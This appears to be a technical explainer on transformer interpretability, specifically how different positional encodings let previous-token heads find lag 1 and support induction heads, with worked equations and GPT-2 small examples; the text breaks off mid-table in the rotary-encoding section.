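# How Positional Encoding Affects Previous-Token Heads and Induction Heads in Transformers

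## Attention, position and the two-head induction circuit

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters). A transformer language model predicts the next token at each position. The central operation in a transformer, attention, lets each token draw information from other tokens. Attention compares tokens by content and has no built-in measure of their order, so designers usually add a positional encoding, which is any method of giving the model information about where tokens are in the sequence.

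An induction head is a component of a transformer that continues a pattern already present in the input. If a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace". This works for arbitrary tokens, even random strings that never occurred in training. Researchers therefore treat induction heads as a basic mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier parts of its input. Most induction heads depend on an earlier head that attends to the preceding token. Finding that token requires positional information, which different positional encodings supply in different ways.

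### Attention in one pass

The model first maps the token $t_i$ at position $i$ to an embedding vector $e(t_i)$. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every later layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because layers exchange information only through it. One layer adds a vector in some subspace, and a later layer reads that subspace with a linear projection. Attention layers usually alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each token's vector separately, so only attention moves information between positions.

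An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. From the residual stream $x_i$, each head computes a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$. The result is the attention score, where $d_h$ is the number of dimensions in the head:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

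The distance $i - j$ is the lag. The current token is at lag 0 and the preceding token at lag 1.

A language model also applies a causal mask, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Without it, the model could read the answers it has to predict during training. The softmax function turns the permitted scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

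$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

Finally, the head averages the values with these weights, projects the result, and adds it to the residual stream, so $x_i$ becomes $x_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$.

Queries and keys alone determine where a head attends, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from there, so a positional encoding can change one without changing the other. The softmax makes each token's attention weight depend on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. If one token has a score of 6 and all the others have 0, that token receives 99% of the weight among four tokens but 29% among a thousand.

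No term in the score depends directly on $i$ or $j$. As a result, in attention without a mask, shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Li (2026) states this as an identity in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, a technical survey. Without a mask, "dog" would receive the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". The causal mask breaks this symmetry, and a transformer can recover position from the mask alone.

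### The circuit on the input "A B C A"

The induction circuit consists of a previous-token head and an induction head in a later layer. For example, the input might be "A B C A", preceded by a special start token as in the models of Elhage and colleagues. If the pattern repeats, the next token is B.

The previous-token head acts first, attending at each position to lag 1 and copying that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. The copy goes into a separate subspace, so it does not overwrite the current token's identity. When B follows A, the residual stream at B then encodes both that the current token is B and that the preceding token is A.

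The induction head acts in a later layer. At the second A, its query encodes the current token, A. Its keys come from the copies that the previous-token head made.

| Position | Token | Preceding token, as copied by the previous-token head | Matches the query "A" from position 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | start token | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | A | C | no |

The only match is at position 2. The induction head attends there and copies the token, B, which raises the model's score for B as the next token. The first A, at position 1, gets no special attention even though it is the same token as the current one, because the induction head's keys encode the token before each position. When the current token has not appeared earlier, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the start token and contribute nothing.

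The link between the two heads is key composition (K-composition in the literature): the output of one head becomes part of the key of a later head. Ignoring normalisation and contributions from other components, the induction head's score is proportional to

$$\sum_{m \le j} a^{\text{prev}}_{jm} \; e(t_i)^{\top} W e(t_m), \qquad W = W_Q^{\top} W_K W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}}$$

Here $a^{\text{prev}}$ is the attention weights of the previous-token head, and $W$ is the product of the two heads' weight matrices. If the previous-token head puts all its weight on lag 1, the sum reduces to a comparison between the current token $t_i$ and the token $t_{j-1}$ that precedes the attended position. The circuit works when $W$ gives high values to pairs of identical tokens and low values to other pairs.

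By the same formula, if the previous-token head is imprecise and puts a third of its weight on lag 2, the key at C in the example partly encodes A, and some of the induction head's attention shifts from B to C. Real heads do spread their attention somewhat. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the previous-token head in the first layer attended mainly to the preceding token and less to the current token and the one at lag 2. They later added a correction to the paper showing that two of the model's induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens.

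A single layer cannot implement the induction circuit. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ depends on the contents of their residual streams, and before any attention the stream at $j$ contains no information about the token at $j-1$. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) compared one- and two-layer transformers on synthetic text in which certain trigger characters each had a successor chosen at random for each sequence. A model could predict those successors only by finding an earlier occurrence of the trigger. Two-layer transformers predicted more than 99% of them correctly when the triggers were the same in all sequences and 95% when the triggers also varied. One-layer transformers reached about 55%.

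An experiment by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, isolates the contribution of the earlier head. They built the shift by one position into the architecture, replacing each key with a trainable mixture of itself and its predecessor:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1 and each head learns its own $\alpha$. One-layer models, which otherwise acquire little in-context learning, now acquired it, and two-layer models did so earlier in training than their unmodified counterparts. With access to the key at lag 1, a model no longer needs a previous-token head.

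Key composition also appears in models not designed for study. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, picks the right name at the end of sentences in which one person gives something to another. The study altered what individual heads contribute to the induction heads' keys and measured the effect on the answer. Head 11 in layer 4 and head 2 in layer 2 stood out, and both attend mainly to the preceding token. Models with position vectors in their residual stream can also form induction heads through a different algorithm, which shifts a stored position by one step.

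### The repeated-sequence test and its two scores

To find previous-token heads and induction heads in a trained model, researchers usually draw a block of $n$ random tokens from the vocabulary, repeat it once, and record where each head attends. Random tokens remove the statistics of language, so only the repetition can help the model predict the second copy. *Interpretability in the Wild* used blocks of 100 tokens and defined two scores on the resulting sequence of $2n$ tokens.

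The previous-token score is the average attention weight at lag 1:

$$\frac{1}{2n-1} \sum_{i=2}^{2n} a_{i,\,i-1}$$

The induction score is the average weight that tokens in the second copy give to the token which followed their first occurrence:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

With $n = 100$, the attended token is at lag 99. A perfect head has an induction score of 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over all permitted tokens scores about 0.007. In GPT-2 small, the two previous-token heads found through the name task also had the highest previous-token scores on random tokens, and two of the task's induction heads were among the five with the highest induction scores. This agreement is useful evidence because the name task and the random tokens share only the mechanism.

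The induction score measures only half of Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head. They require both prefix matching, which is the attention pattern described above, and copying, which means that the head's output raises the model's score for the attended token. A head could match prefixes without copying anything useful, but in practice the two tend to go together. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found that attention-based matching scores and copying scores were correlated for heads in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Intervention experiments give stronger evidence that the attention pattern itself matters. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that removing induction heads hurt in-context learning far more than removing an equal share of random heads. Blocking only their induction-type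 attention, with the heads otherwise intact, did at least as much damage.

Every correct target in this test lies at the same lag, so a head that attends mostly to lag 99, based on position alone, would score well on blocks of 100 tokens without matching any content. Repeating the test with blocks of several lengths rules this out.

*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applied the test to SpiritLM, a speech and text model, using random sequences of text tokens, of speech tokens and of the two interleaved. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) use the name "induction score" for the same average taken over ordinary text instead of random repeats. With it, they found induction heads across all layers of Anthropic's commercial model Claude Haiku 3.5. The heads in later layers match more loosely. For example, when one of them reaches "gleam" at the end of a line of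 verse, it attends to the line break after "dream", because it matches the vowel sound rather than the token. Neither version of the score detects such a head well, because both count only exact repeats.

### What the studies of 2021 and 2022 found

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021 by reverse-engineering transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLPs. They found the heads only in the two-layer models. When they ran a two-layer model on a random sequence repeated three times, its induction heads attended to the tokens their theory predicted.

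In 2022 Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference stayed below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) until the model had seen about 2.5 billion tokens. It rose to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, in the geometric mean, at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared abruptly in the same window, and the training loss showed a bump there. For the large models, this window fell within the first 1 to 2% of training.

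"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. The evidence is stronger for small models without MLPs, where removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For the full-scale models, the paper has no removal experiments and relies on the fact that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning sharply improved. Other mechanisms that need two layers could have formed in the same window. Each model was also trained only once, and all models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order.

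Independent checks support the mechanism. In a comment published alongside the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described two-layer models in which his team replaced the heads' learned attention with idealised patterns. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. For the induction head, an idealised induction pattern recovered only about 65%, and another 10% once the pattern included matches on two preceding tokens. The previous-token head is thus almost purely positional, while the induction head does more than the textbook rule describes.

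### Five ways to supply position

Positional encodings differ in where they enter the computation. Of the five schemes compared here, two act on the embedding, one acts on queries and keys, one acts on the attention score, and one applies no positional encoding.

A learned absolute encoding is a table with one trained vector $p_i$ for each position, up to a fixed maximum length. The model adds this vector to the token embedding before the first layer:

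$$x_i = e(t_i) + p_i$$

A sinusoidal encoding also adds a vector to the embedding, but a fixed formula supplies its entries. For a model of width $d$, the entries come in pairs, and pair $r$ has its own frequency $\theta_r$:

$$p_{i,2r} = \sin(i\,\theta_r), \qquad p_{i,2r+1} = \cos(i\,\theta_r), \qquad \theta_r = 10000^{-2r/d}$$

High frequencies distinguish neighbouring positions and low frequencies distinguish distant ones. Under both schemes, the residual stream carries the position vector, so later layers can read it and heads can copy it from one token to another.

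The models of Elhage and colleagues and of Olsson and colleagues used a less common variant, which adds sinusoidal vectors just before the multiplication by $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in every layer. This keeps position vectors out of the residual stream, so these models could not use the alternative induction algorithm based on stored positions. That affects how far the findings carry over to other models.

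Rotary position embedding (RoPE) leaves the embedding alone and rotates queries and keys. It splits each of these vectors into pairs of coordinates and turns pair $r$ at position $i$ through the angle $i\,\theta_r$, with $d_h$ in place of $d$ in the frequency formula. If $R_i$ denotes the whole rotation at position $i$, the score uses the product

$$(R_i q_i) \cdot (R_j k_j) = q_i^{\top} R_{j-i}\, k_j$$

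Each vector rotates by an amount that depends on its absolute position, but the product depends on position only through the difference $j - i$. Values usually stay unrotated, so position affects where a head attends but not what it copies.

Attention with linear biases (ALiBi) acts on the score. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the lag:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} - \mu\,(i - j)$$

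The slope $\mu$ is a positive constant that the designer fixes for each head, so tokens further back get a larger penalty, whatever their content.

A transformer with no explicit positional encoding (NoPE; some papers write NoPos) uses the token embedding and the plain score:

$$x_i = e(t_i), \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Nothing in these expressions depends on position, and the causal mask is the only thing that treats earlier and later tokens differently.

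### Which part of the circuit needs position

In Bietti and colleagues' diagram of the circuit, the previous-token head matches position vectors, pairing position $i$ with position $i-1$, and the induction head matches token identities. The previous-token head therefore needs relative position information precise enough to distinguish lag 1 from lag 0 and lag 2 everywhere in the sequence. It cannot use content instead, because the preceding token can be any token.

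The induction head, in its textbook form, needs no positional information of its own, because the copied predecessor identifies the earlier occurrence at any distance. A positional encoding can still interfere with this match. RoPE rotates the induction head's queries and keys just as it rotates those of the previous-token head, and ALiBi lowers the score of a correct match in proportion to its distance. Each of the five schemes therefore raises two separate questions: how sharply it lets a head attend to the previous token, and how much it disturbs content matching when the matching token is far back.

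## Previous-token heads with learned absolute and sinusoidal encodings

With a learned absolute or sinusoidal encoding, a previous-token head in the first layer has to find lag 1 from $x_i = e(t_i) + p_i$, a sum of content and position. If $M = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ is the product of the head's query and key matrices, the attention score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} M x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The head works if $M$ gives a high value whenever $j = i - 1$, whatever the two tokens are.

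### A lookup table stored in the weights

Bietti and colleagues give an explicit matrix with this property. For sequences of up to $T$ tokens, it has one term for every position after the first:

$$M = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^{\top}$$

Each term pairs a query from position $t$ with a key from position $t-1$. Suppose that all position vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. For a query at position $i$, the product $p_i^{\top} p_t$ is then zero except at $t = i$. Only one term of the sum survives:

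$$p_i^{\top} M\, p_j = p_{i-1}^{\top} p_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = i-1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A larger $M$ gives sharper attention. If the score at lag 1 is $\beta$ and every other score is 0, the preceding token receives a weight of $e^{\beta} / (e^{\beta} + i - 1)$. A weight of 99% requires a $\beta$ of about 6.8 at position 10 and about 11.5 at position 1,000, because more tokens compete at later positions. *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (Sander, Giryes and colleagues, 2024) proves that attention based on position alone can approximate a perfect previous-token pattern to any precision. The match is never exact, because the softmax gives every permitted token some weight.

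Position vectors in real models are not exactly orthogonal. Bietti and colleagues used 128-dimensional position vectors for sequences of 256 tokens, but at most 128 such vectors can be mutually orthogonal. They chose the vectors at random and kept them fixed. Two random vectors of this size typically overlap by about 0.09, and these overlaps add up across the 255 terms of $M$. A rough calculation puts the typical error in $p_i^{\top} M\, p_j$ at 0.18, compared with a value of 1 for the correct token. The correct token still stands out, but less clearly than it would with orthogonal vectors.

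With a learned encoding, the lookup needs a separate association for every position. The head has to learn each one in training, and learning the association between positions 50 and 49 doesn't help it learn the one between positions 51 and 50. This is one reason why heads learn late positions more slowly than early ones.

The lookup can also need more dimensions than a single head has. Bietti and colleagues simplified their model by fixing the query matrix, which left the key matrix at full size. In a standard transformer, the rank of $M$ cannot exceed the head dimension $d_h$. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions divided among 12 heads, or 64 per head, and 1,024 positions. With orthogonal position vectors, the lookup would need a matrix of rank 1,023. A head in GPT-2 small can therefore find lag 1 at every position only if the position vectors share some structure that a matrix of rank 64 or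 less can use.

### One rotation for every position

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, chose sinusoidal encodings because a shift by a fixed number of positions is a linear operation on the position vector. The paper hypothesized that this would make it easy for a model to learn to attend by relative position.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) writes out the matrix for a shift of any size. For one step back, the angle-sum identities give

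$$\begin{bmatrix} \sin((i-1)\theta_r) \\ \cos((i-1)\theta_r) \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\theta_r & -\sin\theta_r \\ \sin\theta_r & \cos\theta_r \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \sin(i\,\theta_r) \\ \cos(i\,\theta_r) \end{bmatrix}$$

The matrix on the right is a rotation, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out, and it does not contain $i$. Let $B$ be the large matrix with these small rotations along its diagonal, one for each pair of coordinates. Then $p_{i-1} = B\,p_i$ at every position. A head with $M = B^{\top}$ compares each key with the position vector one step before the query:

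$$p_i^{\top} B^{\top} p_j = p_{i-1}^{\top} p_j = \sum_{r} \cos\big((i-j-1)\,\theta_r\big)$$

The score is the sum, over all frequencies, of cos(frequency × (lag − 1)). Every cosine equals 1 at lag 1, so the sum is largest there. Because the score depends only on lag, the same matrix works at position 5 and at position 5,000. Other rotation angles would produce heads that attend to lag 2 or lag 3.

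The peak is symmetric, so lags 0 and 2 always receive equal scores. For a model of width 768, the sum is 384 at lag 1, about 374 at lags 0 and 2, and about 348 at lag 3. If the head scales its scores so that the two neighbours fall 5.3 below the peak, lag 1 receives about 99% of the weight. More distant tokens score so much lower that their number barely affects this weight, so the required scale does not grow with position as it does for the lookup. This also fits the previous-token head in the sinusoidal models of Elhage and colleagues, which gave most of its remaining attention to lags 0 and 2.

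A single 64-dimensional head has room for only 32 of the 384 sine-cosine pairs. The highest frequencies make the peak narrow, but they repeat. The fastest pair has $\theta_0 = 1$ and completes a cycle about every 6.3 positions, so on its own it would score lag 7 almost as high as lag 1. The head also needs lower frequencies to distinguish these lags.

None of this happens without training. *TENER* (2019), a study of transformers that label names in text, proves that the plain dot product of two sinusoidal vectors depends only on the distance between their positions. The product is largest for identical positions and is the same for a token $k$ places to the left as for one $k$ places to the right. When *TENER* inserted random matrices between the two vectors, as in an untrained attention head, the dependence on distance disappeared. The survey *Position Information in Transformers* (2021)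 concludes that separate query and key projections destroy these properties in practice.

That conclusion is too strong for trained heads, because $M = B^{\top}$ is itself a product of such projections and restores the dependence on lag. But training has to find a matrix of this special form, and most other matrices add terms that depend on $i$ and $j$ separately. In *TENER*, a standard transformer reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 46.4 on a small dataset of Chinese social media posts, and a version whose encoding distinguishes left from right reached 57.4. The encoding may not explain the whole gap, because the modified version also dropped some of the learned matrices. The model also had no causal mask, which in a causal language model already rules out tokens on the right.

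*Attention Is All You Need* tried learned position vectors in place of sinusoids and found nearly identical results. The comparison measured the whole model's output quality, so heads in the two versions could have found the previous token in different ways.

### What the token embedding adds to the score

The calculations above use position vectors alone. With the token embeddings included, the numerator of the score has four terms:

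$$x_i^{\top} M x_j = e(t_i)^{\top} M\, e(t_j) + e(t_i)^{\top} M\, p_j + p_i^{\top} M\, e(t_j) + p_i^{\top} M\, p_j$$

*Momentum Attention* (2026) derives this split for sinusoidal vectors and notes that only the last term encodes relative position. The other three interfere with a previous-token head because they change with the words in the text, and a large enough value can draw attention away from the previous token.

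A head can suppress these terms if $M$ responds only to directions that the position vectors occupy and the token embeddings do not. In the lookup construction, this separation comes from near-orthogonality and is imperfect in a small model. With the sizes Bietti and colleagues used, random token embeddings raise the typical error in the score from 0.18 to about 0.31. Late in the sequence, an error that large would sometimes make the literal construction rank the wrong token first. Bietti and colleagues also show in theory that gradient descent can learn to filter out an irrelevant part of such a sum. Their example is a classifier that has to identify a token from its embedding plus a random position vector. With enough dimensions and data, a single idealised gradient step produces a matrix that almost ignores the position vector.

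A trained model can also learn token and position embeddings that lie in nearly separate subspaces, so that adding them works almost like concatenating them. Yedidia reports in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* that most of the variation in GPT-2 small's position embeddings falls within three dimensions, and that the token embeddings lie mostly outside those dimensions. The first layer's query and key matrices are strongly aligned with the main positional directions.

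Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before attention, is another possible source of error. If position vectors varied greatly in length, normalisation would change how much of the rescaled vector describes position. Gibson (2025) finds that, after the first 100 positions, the lengths vary only moderately in three GPT-2 models, and suggests this stability helps limit the effect.

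### The helix in GPT-2's position vectors

GPT-2 small learns a table of 1,024 position vectors with 768 numbers each. The architecture does not relate one vector to the next. Yedidia applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to these vectors and found that three directions account for about 90% of the variance. Along these directions, the vectors form a helix that runs from the first positions to the last. Yedidia examined nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five trained at Stanford, and found a clear helix in all except GPT-2 XL.

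On a helix, moving back one position is the same rotation and shift along the axis at every point. Training therefore turned an unconstrained embedding table into something close to a sinusoidal encoding, in which one small matrix can map every position to the one before it. Yedidia leaves open why training produces this shape. A reader of the post suggested that training produces a helix because it lets a head look back a fixed number of tokens with the same operation everywhere. That would be useful because many patterns in text depend on relative word order.

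Sander and colleagues observed a similar tendency in a much simpler model. Each element of their sequences was the previous one multiplied by a fixed factor. The model could learn a separate weight for each pair of positions, but after training the weights depended mainly on the lag between the positions. When consecutive elements differed only slightly, training also spread the weights smoothly over several recent positions.

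Learned encodings do not always develop this periodic structure. Among Meta's OPT language models, the 350-million-parameter version has position vectors whose similarity rises and falls periodically with distance, as in GPT-2. The 125-million-parameter version and those larger than 350 million parameters lack this pattern.

A helix makes it easy to express a shift, but a thousand positions share a few turns, so neighbouring vectors are almost the same and a previous-token head has difficulty telling them apart. As a simplification, suppose the vectors lie on a circle, with neighbouring positions 0.02 radians apart. If the query points directly at the preceding position, that position's score exceeds those of its two neighbours by only $1 - \cos(0.02)$, or about 0.0002. If the query instead points along the circle, at a right angle to the current position's vector, each step changes the score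 by about 0.02, which is 100 times as much, but the highest score then falls on a later position instead of the preceding one.

### How early heads in GPT-2 small find lag 1

Heads in GPT-2 small use this tangent direction, and two further effects move the maximum back to lag 1. On average, 69 of the model's 144 heads attend more to the preceding token (lag 1) than to the token at any other lag, but most of these are weak previous-token heads. The main previous-token heads are L2H2 (layer 2, head 2, counting from 0), L3H3 and L4H11. L3H3 gives lag 1 about twice as much attention as all other lags together, and L4H11 gives it about 100 times as much.

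Blurring the position table gives the first evidence against a simple lookup. Replacing each group of 10 consecutive position vectors with their average would leave a head that looked up exact positions unable to tell the preceding token from its neighbours. Yet the attention patterns of all three heads stay nearly the same, and the model can still copy a word from earlier in a prompt with more than 99% confidence. Its performance starts to break down only with groups of 50 to 100. Two first-layer heads, L0H4 and L0H7, do change substantially, because they have no earlier layer to supply other information and so depend on the table itself.

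The other previous-token heads receive a second position signal from earlier layers, where heads that spread their attention roughly evenly over earlier tokens write it into the residual stream. This signal reflects the causal mask as well as the table. It can be measured by running the model on one word repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the average residual stream, which removes the content of the word. The choice of word makes almost no difference. At layer 2, the resulting vectors form a helix that lies in nearly the same three-dimensional subspace as the original one but follows a different path.

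Head L2H2 finds lag 1 from this new helix in three steps:

1. Its queries point along the helix, so within the neighbourhood of the current token, later positions receive higher scores.
2. The causal mask removes all positions after the current one, which leaves the current token with the highest positional score.
3. The head also gives a lower score to tokens that match the current token. This negative self-attention pushes the current token down, and the preceding token is left with the highest score.

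In a simplified example, the positional score rises by 1.1 with each position, and negative self-attention lowers the current token's score by 5.

| Lag | Positional score | Score after the other two effects | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (next token) | 1.1 | removed by the mask | 0% |
| 0 (current token) | 0 | −5 | 1% |
| 1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 66% |
| 2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | 22% |
| 3 | −3.3 | −3.3 | 7% |
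| 4 and more | −4.4 and lower | −4.4 and lower | 4% |

The weight at lag 1 is about two thirds, as in L3H3, and the rest goes mostly to lags 2 and 3. A steeper slope would sharpen the pattern. The numbers are illustrative, but the raw scores of L2H2 have the same shape. They rise towards the current token, then drop sharply at the current token. Five other early heads, L1H0, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7, have the same drop.

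This method predictably fails when a word occurs twice in a row, because negative self-attention lowers the score of any token that matches the current one, including the preceding token. The attention pattern of L4H11, which depends on the earlier heads, is visibly disturbed at such repeats. A lookup based purely on position would not be affected by which words appear.

### How head L4H11 sharpens the signal

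The raw scores of L4H11 peak at lag 1 instead of dropping at lag 0. A head that only penalises matches with the current token cannot produce such a peak. L4H11 probably combines what earlier previous-token heads have written into the residual stream, so that several imprecise signals that agree on lag 1 produce one precise pattern.

Two experiments support this. One blurs the position signal in the residual stream rather than in the original table, again in groups of 10. Blurring it just before L2H2 badly damages that head's pattern, but blurring just before L4H11 has little effect. The early heads therefore rely on fine positional differences, while L4H11 mostly does not.

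The other experiment leaves the position table intact and prevents every fifth position from attending to the preceding token in layers 0 to 3. This disrupts the pattern of L4H11, as expected if the head depends on information that earlier heads carry forward from the preceding token. The intervention blocks all heads in those layers, so it cannot show which of them matter most. It is also unclear what the early heads write and how L4H11 matches it.

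A third experiment tests the effect on copying. At the end of a prompt in which "turtle" earlier followed "ninja", GPT-2 small predicts "turtle" with a probability of 99%. Editing L4H11's attention pattern makes the head carry "ninja" forward to the position of "pirate" instead. An induction head that searches for a token preceded by "ninja" should then find "pirate". With this edit and the head's output doubled, the model gives "pirate" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 26%.

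Without the doubling, the edit changes the prediction very little, possibly because induction heads also use the output of the earlier previous-token heads, which the edit leaves unchanged. The experiment shows that L4H11 can determine which word the model copies, but not how much the model normally depends on this head alone. *Interpretability in the Wild* had also identified L4H11 using its name task.

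### A two-layer model and its exception at position 0

A head in the first layer of a smaller model is much closer to the textbook solution. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines a two-layer transformer without MLPs, in which head L0H3 attends to the preceding token. The post tests the model on random tokens with position vectors only, with token embeddings only, and with both.

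With position vectors only, the score for a query at position 8 (counting from 0) is highest at position 7. Positions 6 and 8 come next with about equal scores, and all others are far lower. A sum of cosines produces the same symmetric peak, although this model learned its position vectors freely. After the softmax, position 7 receives nearly all the attention. With token embeddings only, the scores are about the same everywhere except at the special start token at position 0, which receives all the attention. With both inputs, the positional peak is weaker but stays at position 7. The head divides most of its attention between positions 0 and 7, and positions 6 and 8 receive about 0.07 each.

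Another head in the same layer peaks at lag 2. With position vectors only, its attention weights are about 0.59 at lag 2, 0.28 at lag 1 and 0.10 at lag 3. Adding the token embeddings spreads its attention over roughly the last five tokens.

The companion post, *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, finds that this model's position vectors also form a helix. The dot product of two vectors falls with distance and then begins to oscillate, much as it does for sinusoidal vectors. These findings and the GPT-2 small experiments each describe a single trained model, and the two models attend to the previous token through different mechanisms. Training can therefore find either solution, but these results don't show how common each one is.

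In both models, the vectors for positions 0 and 1023, the first and last in the table, do not fit the helix. As a result, L0H3 in the two-layer model cannot attend from position 1 back to position 0 when given only position vectors. The post also reports a test of the induction circuit on sequences in which a token A is followed by B and later appears again. When the sequence began with the usual start token, so that A was at position 1, the model gave B an average probability of 0.055 after the second A. Without the start token, A was at position 0, and the probability of B fell to about 0.000007.

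The previous-token head may not be the only cause. The post notes that its value vector, or the induction head's queries and keys, could also behave differently at position 0. This probably comes from training, where the start token normally occupies position 0, so the model didn't need to learn to copy from there. A learned encoding can give one position a vector unlike all the others, whereas a sinusoidal encoding uses the same formula for every position. Without a start token, a repeated-sequence test on such a model can miss an induction circuit that works at every other position.

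## Previous-token heads with rotary encoding

With RoPE, a previous-token head needs queries and keys that the rotation aligns at lag 1. It has no position table to look up and no positional signal to separate from the token content, because RoPE adds no position vector to the token embedding.

### Why only the lag matters

The reason is easiest to see in a single coordinate pair, which turns at a rate of $\theta$ radians per token. Let $\rho(\phi)$ be the $2 \times 2$ matrix that turns a vector through the angle $\phi$. The query at position $i$ becomes $\rho(i\theta)\,q$ and the key at position $j$ becomes $\rho(j\theta)\,k$. Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the turn, and two turns in a row add their angles. The dot product is therefore

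$$\big(\rho(i\theta)\,q\big)^{\top}\big(\rho(j\theta)\,k\big) = q^{\top}\rho(-i\theta)\,\rho(j\theta)\,k = q^{\top}\rho\big((j-i)\theta\big)\,k$$

The absolute positions cancel. If both tokens move 100 places later in the text, both vectors turn a further $100\,\theta$ and the angle between them stays the same. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) points out that the rotation also leaves each vector's length unchanged, so position affects only direction.

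It helps to write each pair in terms of lengths and angles. Let $\alpha_r$ be the angle of the query's pair $r$ before rotation and $\beta_r$ the angle of the key's. Rotation adds $i\theta_r$ to the first and $j\theta_r$ to the second, and the dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Summing over pairs gives the full score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{r} \big|q_i^{(r)}\big|\,\big|k_j^{(r)}\big| \cos\big(\theta_r\,(i-j) + \alpha_r - \beta_r\big)$$

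*Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) derives the same cosine by treating each pair as a complex number. The score is then the real part of the product of the query, the conjugate of the key, and $e^{\mathrm{i}(m-n)\theta}$, where $m$ and $n$ are the two positions.

For given queries and keys, the rotation makes the attention score depend on position only through the lag. From the second layer on, the queries and keys can themselves contain traces of absolute position, because the causal mask leaves such traces in the residual stream.

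### A sum of cosines with its peak at lag 1

In general, the lengths and angles in this formula depend on the words. If a head produces nearly the same query for every token and nearly the same key for every token, the words drop out. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, write the score of such a head as

$$s(\text{lag}) = \sum_{r} A_r \cos\big(\theta_r \times \text{lag} + \varphi_r\big)$$

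The amplitude $A_r$ is the product of the two lengths divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$, and the phase $\varphi_r$ is $\alpha_r - \beta_r$. The architecture fixes the rates, while training sets the amplitudes and phases through $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

Setting every phase to $-\theta_r$ turns each term into $A_r \cos\big(\theta_r(\text{lag} - 1)\big)$, which is largest at lag 1. The unrotated key is then one rotation step ahead of the unrotated query, so if the query has angle $\alpha$, the key has angle $\alpha + \theta$. At position 8, the query has rotated to $\alpha + 8\theta$. The key at position 7 has rotated to $\alpha + \theta + 7\theta$, which is the same angle. The key at position 6 is one step behind the query, and the key at position 8 is one step ahead.

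A head can build the same cosine sum from sinusoidal vectors, but it must then learn a matrix with the right rotation for every sine-cosine pair. With rotary encoding, it only has to learn one fixed query vector and one fixed key vector. A rank-1 matrix can produce each vector if all tokens share some component in the residual stream.

Lag 1 has no special status in this construction. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any nonzero query and any lag, there is a key that makes the score largest at that lag. The paper uses this result to argue against the common explanation that RoPE makes attention fade with distance. The fading appears when queries and keys are identical constant vectors, which start out aligned, so rotation can only reduce their alignment. With queries and keys drawn at random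 from a normal distribution, the expected score was zero at every lag. Models with RoPE therefore learn previous-token heads without a built-in preference for recent tokens.

### Four rotation rates, worked through

An example head with four pairs shows what each rate contributes. Its pairs rotate at 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token, each with amplitude 1 and a phase set for lag 1.

| Lag | Rate 1 | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.001 | Sum |
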